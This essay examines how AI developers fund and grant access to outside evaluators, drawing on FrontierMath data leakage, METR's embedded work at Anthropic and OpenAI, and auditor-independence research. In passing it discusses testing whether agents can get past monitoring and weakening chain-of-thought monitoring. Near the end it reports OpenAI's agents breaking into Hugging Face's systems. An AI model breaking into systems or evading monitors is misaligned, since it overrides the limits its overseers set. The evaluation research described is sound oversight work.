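OpenAI commissioned the original FrontierMath problems, Tiers 1–3, and later a smaller set of research-level problems, Tier 4. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* lists what OpenAI had access to before the benchmark's 2026 correction. OpenAI had all 290 unpublished questions in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them. In Tier 4, it had 28 of the 48 questions, with their solutions. Tier 4 was better protected because OpenAI had not received the other 20 questions, whereas it could have hired mathematicians to solve the 53 questions in Tiers 1–3 whose solutions were held back.

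A model that had memorised solutions should do much worse on problems whose solutions its developer never had. The results come from the GPT-5.4 article and from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*:

| Model and part of the test | Solved, where OpenAI had the solutions | Solved, where Epoch held them back |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
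| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

Epoch saw no evidence of over-fitting in GPT-5.2 Pro's results and no statistically significant differences between GPT-5.4 Pro's results on the held-back problems and on the others. Large-scale memorisation is therefore unlikely, but the comparison could easily miss a small advantage. With only 53 held-back solutions in Tiers 1–3, the gap would have to reach about 15 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance. In Tier 4, both models did better on the held-back problems. Those problems may be easier, which would make it harder to detect any benefit from access to the others.

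Testing a rival's model on the same problems would help show whether access had helped OpenAI's model. Suppose a model from a company without access solved 10% of the 28 Tier 4 problems that OpenAI had and 50% of the other 20. GPT-5.4 Pro would lead it by 15 percentage points on the first group and by 5 on the second, and the larger lead on the problems OpenAI had would be a reason to suspect that access had helped. Epoch can make this comparison because it kept the right to test any company's models.

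Running a test can also expose held-back questions. Epoch tested GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website, so the questions passed through OpenAI's systems, though the solutions did not. For data security, Epoch ran the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 on another company's servers, which was possible because the model is openly available. When only the developer can run a model, the evaluator has to trust the developer not to keep the questions.

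### Why secrecy does not make the questions neutral

Testers can use a held-back set to check whether a model has learned particular answers, but not whether the sponsor chose a subject in which its models were already strong. Suppose the sponsor's model solves 60% of algebra problems and 20% of geometry problems, and a rival's model does the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of each, both score 40%. If the sponsor asks for 80% algebra, its model scores 52% and the rival's scores 28%. Held-back questions with the same mix would produce the same gap, even though neither model had trained on any of the test questions.

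The format can favour some models too. FrontierMath requires answers that a short computer program can return, so it doesn't grade written proofs. The mathematician Jay Pantone accepted AI solutions to two of his Tier 4 problems as valid but noted that they used numerical shortcuts he had not intended. Automatic grading is clearly practical, and there is no evidence that OpenAI chose the format or the subjects to favour its own models. The investor Nat Friedman had also funded a pilot of the basic idea before OpenAI became involved.

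Choosing test problems requires judgement even without a sponsor. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose all 68 problems in FrontierMath Erdős, and Epoch AI calls this approach "highly subjective". A sponsor adds a financial interest in the result and can also decline to fund certain tests, such as one that measures how often its models deceive users.

### The 2026 correction and rising scores

In May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath problems. It released the corrected version in June. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that 135 problems were corrected and 12 removed, together 42% of the original 350. Scores rose but the ranking of models stayed broadly similar, according to *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, from the news aggregator Backlist. For results from before June 2026, comparisons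 between models are therefore more reliable than the percentages.

Secrecy probably let the errors go unnoticed for longer, since only 12 problems were public and few outside mathematicians could check the rest. Epoch corrected problems that it didn't own, which we would not expect from the numerical example above. But the benchmark carries Epoch's name, so Epoch had a reputation to protect.

The best score on Tier 4 had risen quickly before the correction. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro set a record of 13%. GPT-5.2 Pro later reached 31%, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38%. When scores rise this fast, even a short exclusive right to a test may cover much of the test's useful life.

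### Three ways to divide the rights

| Arrangement | Evaluator's reason to build | Credibility of the sponsor's score | Use by others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer owns the test | Strong if the developer pays in advance, weak for later improvements | Low unless the evaluator holds questions back and runs the test itself | Only with the developer's permission |
| Evaluator owns it and licenses the developer | Strong if it can expect several buyers | Higher, if the licence limits access to answers | On the evaluator's terms |
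| Developer has exclusive use for a fixed period, then general release | Depends on the price of the exclusive period | Low at first; outsiders can check the questions after release | Free, but late |

Epoch moved to the second arrangement for FrontierMath: Open Problems, a collection of unsolved problems launched in July 2026. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* states that Epoch alone owns the collection. Nobody knows the answers, so they can't leak. Each problem comes with a verifier, a program that checks whether a proposed solution works, and anyone may buy access to the verifiers. Buyers can check their own attempts as often as they like, while others have to email their solutions to Epoch.

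Epoch can now sell the verifiers to a competitor of OpenAI without OpenAI's permission, which it could not do with the original problems. But OpenAI was the only buyer at launch, so Epoch still relied on it for all the income from the verifiers. Owning a test makes an evaluator less dependent on its sponsor only if other clients want to buy the test.

Exclusive use for a fixed period is a compromise similar to a patent. The developer pays for a head start, and everyone else eventually gets the test. The period is hard to choose. Suppose a test stays difficult enough to be useful for 14 months. If the developer bought 12 months of exclusive use, other developers would have only two months before the test became too easy. If it bought three months, the others would have 11, but it would presumably pay less.

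Releasing a test to everyone also makes its answers available for training. FrontierMath Erdős avoids this at first because its problems had no known solutions when Epoch published them. Once solutions appear, Epoch can exclude every problem solved before a model's training data ended and compare models on the rest. This doesn't work for an ordinary test with known answers, so its owner would have to withhold some questions even after the exclusive period ended.

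## How exclusivity affects access to models and internal information

Developers withhold information from evaluators partly because it could reach a rival. That risk is lower when an evaluator doesn't also work for competitors, so an evaluator might get deeper access by accepting an exclusivity clause. But it would give up the chance to compare developers using internal information from each.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that evaluators don't always have to accept exclusivity in return for access. METR got the deepest access Anthropic offers while also working with OpenAI.

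### What exclusivity can buy

A developer has a reason to share confidential information with an evaluator if the findings are worth more to it than the expected cost of a leak. Suppose the findings from one set of training records would be worth $0.4 million to the developer, and it would lose $50 million if a rival learned their contents. If the evaluator also serves that rival, the chance of a leak might be 1%. The expected loss is then $0.5 million, so the developer withholds the records. If an exclusivity clause cut the chance of a leak to 0.6%, the expected loss would fall to $0.3 million and the developer would share them.

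With these figures, the clause changes the developer's decision only for secrets worth between $40 million and about $67 million. The developer would show the evaluator less valuable secrets even without the clause. It would withhold a $500 million secret even with the clause, because the expected loss would still be $3 million.

The remaining 0.6% covers leaks that exclusivity doesn't prevent, such as theft or an evaluator's employee later taking a job with a rival. METR describes two security incidents from 2026 in its list of updates. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. An evaluator with a single client could suffer the same attacks.

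An exclusivity clause also makes the evaluator's findings harder to interpret. In early 2026, METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same four weeks. An evaluator that works with several developers can tell whether a weakness is common or specific to one company. If one developer says it can't share something, the evaluator knows whether the others did. An exclusive evaluator would know about other developers mainly from what they publish.

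### Which kinds of access carry the most risk

| Kind of access | What an evaluator can check | What a rival could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Final model | What the model can do and how it behaves | Little after release, when the rival can use the model too |
| Early versions | When in training a behaviour appeared | Which stages of training improved the model |
| Versions without safeguards | The full extent of dangerous abilities | Little about how to build a better model |
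| Training data and records | Whether training rewarded harmful behaviour, and what drives progress | Methods, sources of data and use of computing |
| Staff | How the company applies its rules, and what its documents leave out | Plans, and which experiments failed |
| Infrastructure | Whether an AI agent could get past the company's monitoring | Internal software and weak points in its defences |

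Exclusivity should most affect access to training records, staff and infrastructure. It should matter less for access to a model without safeguards, which is dangerous mainly because criminals could misuse it, so the evaluator's security matters more than who its other clients are. Conversations with staff are especially hard to control because a developer can't take back what an engineer said as it could a document.

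Any kind of access can also be of little use. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may not achieve much if evaluators have too few resources or developers give their findings little weight. A developer might agree to open its training records because of an exclusivity clause, but the clause wouldn't oblige it to act on the evaluator's findings.

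### The proposed bar on working inside two developers

In October 2026, Reuters reported on private negotiations between evaluators and the two largest developers that had promised embedded evaluation, Anthropic and OpenAI. Two people familiar with the talks said the companies feared embedded staff could take proprietary information to rivals. One of them, whom Reuters did not name, said the parties were discussing whether developers' employees would watch the embedded teams at work and whether evaluators embedded at one developer would be barred from working at another at the same time.

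The evidence for the proposed bar therefore comes from one anonymous source, and the bar was still under discussion. The responses Reuters reported from both companies concerned control over publication and neither confirmed nor denied the bar. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said that it did not seek to approve the full text of reports and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information.

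The proposal could apply to individual evaluators or to whole organisations. In the first case, METR could place one team at Anthropic and another at OpenAI, and would lose only the freedom to move people between them. In the second, METR would have to choose one developer. The first reading fits what happened next. METR placed six people at Anthropic in October, and OpenAI announced an embedded assessment by METR in mid-November. The developers either dropped the organisation-wide version or never wanted it, at least for METR.

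Even a narrow exclusivity clause would do a lot of harm in a small field, because the person who has just spent three weeks learning to defeat one company's monitoring system is probably the best person to test the next company's.

### Anthropic's three tiers

In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, days after the Reuters report, Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of the information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. It therefore gives evaluators deep access and has them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. Its stated aim is for evaluators to understand its systems as well as the company does.

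The post describes three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can redact parts of the report. The third adds employee-like access. Reuters reported that METR is the only evaluator in the third tier and that six of its staff have roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. According to Infobae, Anthropic's employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on whether models follow their developer's intentions.

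Anthropic excludes three categories of information: customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture (the design of the network). It can't veto METR's publications but can require redactions in narrow categories it defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

An evaluator's tier does not appear to depend on exclusivity. SecureBio is in the lowest tier and METR in the highest, yet both have also tested OpenAI's models. They differ more in their history with Anthropic. METR had reviewed several of the company's risk reports over the previous year, while SecureBio had published one pilot review and was working on its second, which covered the chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access after that review. METR's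 record of careful work therefore seems to have earned it access that might otherwise have required an exclusivity clause.

Anthropic compares the scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Bank supervision is closer to a dedicated team than to an exclusive contract, because each examiner works inside one bank while the regulator supervises many.

### Would exclusivity open the model architecture?

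An exclusive evaluator would probably still not see customer data or legally privileged material, because sharing either could breach Anthropic's duties to its customers or weaken the privilege. But an exclusivity clause would partly remove one plausible reason for Anthropic to withhold its models' architecture, which is that METR also works with other developers. A rival could copy a good design choice, and an engineer who has seen one can remember it without taking any documents.

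However, the clause would have to last beyond the contract. If it ended on the team's last day, the design would be safe only until the evaluator took its next client. Architecture may also be too valuable to show to any outsider, like the $500 million secret in the example.

Some risks are harder to assess when evaluators can't see the details of a model's design. Developers monitor their models partly by reading the chain of thought, and this monitoring would be less reliable if a model's design let it do more of its reasoning without writing it down. An evaluator could ask Anthropic whether a model works this way without asking for the whole design, but it would then have to trust the answer or look for signs in the model's behaviour.

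### What METR saw in its eleven-week assessment

METR's largest published assessment of Anthropic shows how much an evaluator with other clients can see. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examined whether AI is speeding up Anthropic's development of AI, which could lead to dangerous abilities sooner than expected. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said this work began well before the embedded evaluator programme and is separate from it, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The terms he and METR describe are therefore not those of the October announcement.

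Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October with about two and a half full-time-equivalent staff. That is roughly 28 weeks of one person's work. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data. The assessment began the day after METR and Redwood Research finished their three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring system, so Anthropic let METR in even though it had just worked for a rival.

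thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, relays METR's summary of what it could examine. The material included:

- test scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks
- records of computing use and of how efficiently Anthropic trained its models
- headcount, and which staff had contributed to which advances
- surveys in which teams estimated how much AI helped them
- the amount of code written and the money spent on running AI agents.

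METR also held about 15 interviews and met frequently with two Anthropic researchers who METR believes know more than anyone else at the company about measuring this acceleration. However, the interviews left out particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic refused to provide relevant information that it considered too sensitive.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main measurement was an index that combines many benchmark scores. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had gained on this index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

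Bot Mutiny notes that including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less specialised in benchmarks than its rivals' models. Internal records from a second developer would help in choosing between these explanations, but an exclusive evaluator could not get them.

Access to private documents clearly helped METR assess the risk from Anthropic's models. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In a companion paper, *Review of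 the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. People who read only the public report would have had little reason to suspect that the threshold might have been crossed.

### What readers could no longer check

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the public version, a much broader right than the one it described in October. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether important findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic did not redact METR's highest-level conclusions, but it did redact most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

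METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It also saw no convincing sign of a bottleneck that would slow progress within 12 months. Readers can't properly check either conclusion because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as thezvi complains, and the redactions also limited how much detail METR could publish about its estimates.

Some weaker evidence remained available. Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* This figure came partly from informal polls, and people are poor judges of how long a task would have taken them without help. METR found such reports hard to interpret.

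The redactions matter more because the missing evidence was ambiguous. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Another expert might have reached a different conclusion from the same records.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) had made the general argument six weeks earlier. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but was writing in her own name. She thinks the science of how AI might escape human control is too young for outsiders to rely on an evaluator's verdict. There are no settled methods for measuring the risk, and the public needs to see the evidence to develop them. An evaluator of AI risk has few agreed rules to apply, unlike an accountant reporting whether a company followed the accounting rules.

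McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the causes of the speedup are commercially sensitive and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would increase the danger METR was studying. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision but said the company was still weighing the pros and cons.

The safety argument is reasonable, since a detailed account of how to speed up AI research could help every developer do it. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's business, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. Outsiders can't tell how much each reason contributed to a particular redaction.

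An exclusive contract would not have prevented the redactions. Anthropic told METR that they were meant to remove information that could speed up other developers, and those developers can read a public report no matter who writes it. Exclusivity may let an evaluator see more, but it gives the developer being evaluated no reason to publish more.

A second evaluator with access to the full evidence could check the first without revealing any of it to competitors. A government body could do the same, and thezvi wants Congress to demand the full report. If Anthropic had promised METR to use no other evaluator, it could not have brought in a second one when readers most needed that check.

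### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. It said assessors would get some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on what each assessment needed. These resources include early versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with the researchers responsible.

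METR is first assessing one training run, within which it can set its own priorities and examine samples of the model's versions, training behaviour and monitoring records. OpenAI acknowledges that this scope is narrower than the survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring, but not yet on its scope.

thezvi argues that none of this amounts to the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. The pilots are short, the assessors can't read the company's internal messages on Slack, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher, recalled evaluators bargaining over small improvements in access and asking colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise. In his account, nobody had a good answer.

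METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, but it has employee-like access at Anthropic and much narrower access at OpenAI. Its work for a rival can't explain the difference, because both companies share their evaluator with a competitor. OpenAI may be more cautious, or it may have started later, since it calls these assessments a first phase. Transluce's six-week pilot, for example, may lead to another eight weeks with broader access in early 2027.

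Goodfire's staff will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, which is hard to do without learning something about the models' architecture. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of what it learns. According to a report in The Information, relayed by thezvi, OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire declined. A purchase would have been the strictest form of exclusivity. OpenAI could have shown Goodfire's staff anything, but they would no longer have been outside evaluators.

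### Narrower ways to protect secrets

Developers can reduce the risk of leaks without restricting whom the evaluator serves. An information barrier stops evaluator staff who work with one developer from sharing what they learn with colleagues who work with other developers. METR sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to "internally siloed", so it could use the strictest level to keep Anthropic's secrets from staff who work with OpenAI.

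An information barrier between an evaluator's teams makes the evaluation less thorough, because the evaluator's other experts can't review the team's work or point out that a rival had the same weakness. Developers therefore lose part of the benefit of sharing an evaluator. Barriers are also difficult for small organisations. If METR had only two people who could test a certain kind of monitoring, it might have to put one on each side, with nobody to check either person's work. Managers who approve both reports would still see both companies' information, and the developer has to trust the evaluator to enforce the barrier.

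OpenAI's November protocols include a waiting period, which protects the internal information people remember after an assignment ends. If each of the six people on Apollo's team had to wait three months after their four months at OpenAI, they would be unavailable to rivals for seven months. An evaluator that wanted six people embedded somewhere at all times would then need between ten and eleven. Staff could still test public models while they waited.

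The right length for a waiting period depends on how quickly the information loses value. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic completed training runs for three unreleased models between July and October 2026. Information about the first run was probably less valuable by the time the third finished. A general method for training models more efficiently could stay useful for much longer, so a short wait protects plans and results better than it protects methods.

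Developers can also keep their files on their own equipment. The two researchers who tested OpenAI's monitoring for METR and Redwood used OpenAI's devices, which "never left the premises", according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. This makes copying difficult but doesn't stop people from remembering what they read. It also prevents evaluators from analysing the data with tools on their own computers or taking it to a colleague. The developer could also monitor the devices and learn which files interested the evaluator.

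OpenAI's staff also accompanied the two researchers on site. A knowledgeable escort can keep evaluators out of unrelated projects and save time by explaining the systems. But employees may be less willing to describe a problem when a colleague is listening. In October, METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, which would be impossible if an escort always had to be present.

Under a related rule in its agreement, Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it in these conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule guards against mistakes and misunderstandings. But if an employee reveals something damaging that no document records, OpenAI can keep it out of the report by declining to confirm it, though Apollo may then tell readers that OpenAI declined.

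These measures leave the evaluator free to serve other developers, but several of them together could obstruct an evaluation more than an exclusivity clause would. An exclusive team that could talk to anyone in private might learn more about one company than a shared team with an escort and a locked-down laptop. But a clause that binds the whole organisation also keeps rivals from using its skills, while supervision hinders only the evaluation that needs it. On-site devices give code and data much of the protection that a developer might want from exclusivity. Because people also remember what they saw, a developer can require a waiting period for the few who saw the most sensitive material, which is more precise than a ban on their whole organisation.

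## How dependence on one developer affects findings

Deep access is of little use if the evaluator softens its findings, and that risk is greater when one developer provides all of the evaluator's income. Economists first studied this problem in accounting, where companies choose and pay the firms that check their books.

### Why other clients can keep an auditor honest

An auditor earns a quasi-rent from an existing client partly because it already knows the client's business, which a newcomer would have to learn. The client can end this income by switching auditors, so an auditor that finds a serious problem has a reason not to report it.

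DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, argued that an auditor's other clients give it a reason to be honest. Companies hire auditors to reassure investors, and a discredited auditor can't do that. If an auditor covers up for one client and the others find out, they may all leave. The future profits it expects from them (its "quasi-rents") therefore act as a bond that it forfeits if caught cheating. An auditor with many clients has more to lose, so DeAngelo expected larger firms to do better audits.

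Suppose each of an AI evaluator's clients is worth $5 million in future quasi-rents, and the evaluator finds a serious weakness in one client's model. If it publishes an adverse report, there is a 40% chance that this client will leave, an expected loss of $2 million. If it conceals the weakness, there is a 20% chance that someone will expose the concealment, and the evaluator will then lose every client. With five clients, the expected loss from concealment is $5 million, so the evaluator is better off publishing. With only one client, that expected loss falls to $1 million, and the evaluator is better off concealing the weakness.

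| Number of clients | Expected cost of an adverse report | Expected cost of concealment | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2m | $1m | Concealment |
| 2 | $2m | $2m | Neither |
| 5 | $2m | $5m | Adverse report |

The $5 million figure doesn't affect the choice if every client is worth the same. If *r* is the chance that an adverse report drives the client away, *e* the chance that dishonesty is exposed and *n* the number of clients, honesty is cheaper when *e* × *n* is greater than *r*. Here that requires more than two clients.

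If clients differ in size, the evaluator's incentive to stay silent about one of them depends on that client's share of its total quasi-rents. With these probabilities, silence costs less than an adverse report if the share is more than half. Suppose one client is worth $15 million and four others are worth $2.5 million each. An adverse report on the large client would cost $6 million in expectation and concealment would cost $5 million, so the evaluator would be better off keeping quiet even with five clients. A clause that bars it from serving rivals raises the developer's share of the evaluator's income from developers to 100%, but a very large contract can have much the same effect without one.

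If an exclusive contract instead binds the developer to use no other evaluator, the developer can't punish an adverse report by switching until the contract ends. If this cut the chance of losing the client from 40% to 10%, an evaluator with one client would expect to lose $0.5 million by reporting honestly and $1 million by concealing the weakness. But a second evaluator is also among those most likely to discover a cover-up. If having no second evaluator cut the chance of exposure from 20% to 5%, the expected loss from concealment would fall to $0.25 million, again less than the loss from honesty.

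### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation treats the evaluator as interested only in money. Many people who evaluate AI models took up the work because they worry about the risks, and they may publish an adverse finding even if it loses them money. Professional ethics can therefore keep an evaluator honest even when it has only one client.

Legal liability would also make concealment more expensive. Suppose the evaluator with one client also had to pay $6 million, if exposed, to people harmed by the weakness it had hidden. It would then have a 20% chance of losing $11 million, an expected loss of $2.2 million, which is slightly more than the cost of honesty. Donors withdrawing $6 million in future grants after a cover-up would have the same effect. METR's $71 million in commitments gives it something to lose besides its relationship with any one developer.

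Other omissions make the calculation too optimistic. An evaluator can soften a finding without suppressing it, by moving it to an appendix or writing "some evidence" where its draft had "strong evidence". Nobody is likely to expose such a change as a cover-up, so the bond does little to discourage it.

DeAngelo's argument also depends on the other clients wanting an honest evaluator. A company whose investors rely on its audit has a reason to want an honest auditor, but an AI developer that can release models without anyone's approval may prefer an evaluator that causes no trouble. If an adverse report on one developer also gave the evaluator a 20% chance of losing each of its other clients, then with five clients honesty would cost an expected $6 million and concealment $5 million. Each additional client would add $1 million to both figures, so concealment would remain cheaper however many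 clients the evaluator had.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on paid inspectors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied an audit system that the state's High Court introduced in 1996. Plants likely to pollute heavily had to submit a yearly audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited in three seasons to measure pollution and sent the results to the plant and the regulator.

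Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the results were unreliable. Plants that reported a price paid about $480 on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, would have cost about $800. Some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants in two industrial regions to a different system, in which they chose each plant's auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900 from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' were paid more.

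Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For particulate matter, an air pollutant, they reported 7% of readings above the limit, but the engineers found 59% above it. The auditors also reported 73% of readings in a narrow band just below the limit, low enough to comply but not so low as to look suspicious. The engineers found only 19% in that band.

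The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some false reporting seems to have continued, since 39% of the auditors' particulate readings still fell in the band just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers' readings. In response to the more accurate reports, the plants' average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because the dirtiest plants cut their emissions.

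Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. These firms reported higher pollution at plants that hadn't chosen them, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. This is also evidence that the bias wasn't purely psychological. Duflo and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that auditors deeply involved in their clients' interests can't remain impartial, but if that were the whole explanation, changing the incentives would have made little difference.

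The risk of losing other clients, which DeAngelo treated as a bond, did little to keep Gujarat's auditors honest under the old system. An audit team could serve up to 15 plants a year, and a dishonest firm would have lost every client if the regulator took away its certificate. But nobody checked the auditors' work closely, and a reputation for leniency could attract other plants. An AI evaluator with several clients would be in a similar position if its reports were hard to verify and developers could choose whichever evaluator suited them.

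Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Higher pay alone probably wouldn't have been enough. The researchers estimated that an auditor who began taking real measurements would spend about $520 more per audit, while the new fee was about $420 above the old average price. They also argue that the changes reinforced one another. A plant could still bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody repeated the measurements, and an auditor that hoped to be rehired would still have a reason to be lenient. The flat fee also protected the plants. Without it, an auditor that a plant couldn't dismiss might have demanded money for a good report.

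Gujarat's results may not carry over fully to AI. An engineer can return to the same chimney ten days later and measure the same pollutant with the same equipment. An evaluator's judgement about whether a developer could lose control of its AI agents is much harder to check. Gujarat's regulator also had a record of punishing polluters, and about 10% of the plants had their water or electricity cut off at least once in the year before the study. The threat of punishment gave plants a reason to clean up when the reports became more honest. In most places, AI developers face no comparable penalty for a bad evaluation.

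### Credit ratings and company accounts

Credit rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, and the borrowers often pay for the ratings. Strobl and Xia (2011), whose study Duflo and colleagues summarise, compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The gap was wider where the first agency plausibly had more business at stake. DeAngelo's theory predicts this, although companies that bring an agency a lot of business may also be harder to rate for other reasons.

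Griffin and Tang (2011), also summarised there, compared how two teams within one agency judged collateralised debt obligations, bundles of debt that banks divided up and sold to investors. The internal surveillance team was more accurate than the ratings team, which was more concerned with winning business, and the difference between their judgments helped predict later downgrades. Both teams worked for the same firm, so its total number of clients can't explain why one was more accurate.

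The evidence from financial auditing is more mixed. Geng, Zhang and Zhou (2019) studied the aftermath of the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. The collapse reduced competition between auditors more in some American cities than in others. They found that competition raised the interest and other costs that client companies paid on bank loans. The effect was larger where a client provided more of its auditor's income and where others monitored the client's financial reporting less closely.

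Their explanation is that clients can put more pressure on auditors that are competing for business, so banks trust the accounts less. This is better evidence about whether auditors appear independent than about whether they are, because a bank may charge more for a loan even if the auditor has done nothing wrong. It also suggests that adding evaluators to the AI market would not by itself make their findings more candid, since developers who could choose freely among evaluators could look for a lenient one.

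Other studies contradict the prediction that auditors are more lenient with their most important clients. Francis, Mehta and Zhao (2015) cite two, Reynolds and Francis (2000) and Li (2009), in which auditors reported more conservatively when a client was large relative to the office that audited it. One plausible explanation is that failing to report a problem at a large company damages the auditor's reputation more and leads to larger lawsuits. If so, the expected loss from concealing a problem rises with the value of the client, and may rise faster.

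The evidence on firm size is also less clear than DeAngelo's argument suggests. Francis writes that his early studies suggested large audit firms do better audits, but that later research found this only under particular conditions. One reason may be that the people who write a report do not share equally in the firm's losses. A partner whose bonus depends on keeping one client may care more about that client than about the firm's thousand others.

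These results make it unsafe to assume that an AI evaluator will become more lenient as a developer becomes more important to it. But AI evaluators face much weaker restraints than financial auditors do. A company's collapse can expose a bad audit, and investors who lost money can sue the auditor. If an AI evaluator plays down a weakness and nothing goes wrong for two years, the developer may have replaced the model before anyone finds out. The auditors in these studies also generally had other clients, so the results don't show what would happen if a contract allowed them only one.

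### When an unpaid evaluator depends on access

An evaluator that refuses fees can still depend on a developer for access. In summer 2026, for example, two METR employees and one from Redwood Research carried out an investigation at OpenAI after the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) state in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they took no payment from OpenAI, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models to analyse the data.

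They also disclose that METR's work relies on strong working relationships with AI companies. They knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents, and this affected their judgement in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They still stand by their substantive claims and their conclusions on the questions they had agreed to investigate.

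METR was worried about how developers in general would react, so having Anthropic as a second partner would not have removed the pressure. The worry may not have been selfish, because the researchers wanted companies to share information about dangerous behaviour voluntarily, and other companies might have become more secretive if OpenAI suffered for doing so. Professional ethics may be a weak defence against this pressure, because evaluators can soften their wording for reasons they believe are good for the public.

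The investigation also provides some evidence that an evaluator can be candid without losing access. OpenAI originally planned for the researchers to spend two days on its premises. They began with about 80 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and received about 200 more when they asked for broader data. In their first report to OpenAI, they wrote that they couldn't draw confident conclusions because they didn't know how complete the material was.

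OpenAI invited the researchers back for two days in early August to answer questions about the data. The researchers had also sent a detailed request for more data, but offered to continue without it if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI accepted the offer, saying that collecting everything would take too long.

During the second visit, the researchers checked how much they were missing. They took 100 random messages from a board that the agents had used to communicate. Fifteen related to the Hugging Face attack, and the researchers could trace only three of those to an agent whose transcript they had. In their second report, they warned that they might have missed important events. OpenAI then repeated the check with a larger sample, estimated that the researchers had seen roughly 30% of the relevant activity, and invited them back for two more days. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts,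 which they believed covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

The researchers told OpenAI twice that their evidence was incomplete, and both times they got more. An evaluator that could publicly report missing evidence may have some bargaining power, even if it has no other way to put pressure on the developer. But OpenAI was dealing with a serious public incident and had a lot to gain from a credible outside investigation. A developer might respond differently if an evaluator complained about missing data in a routine test.

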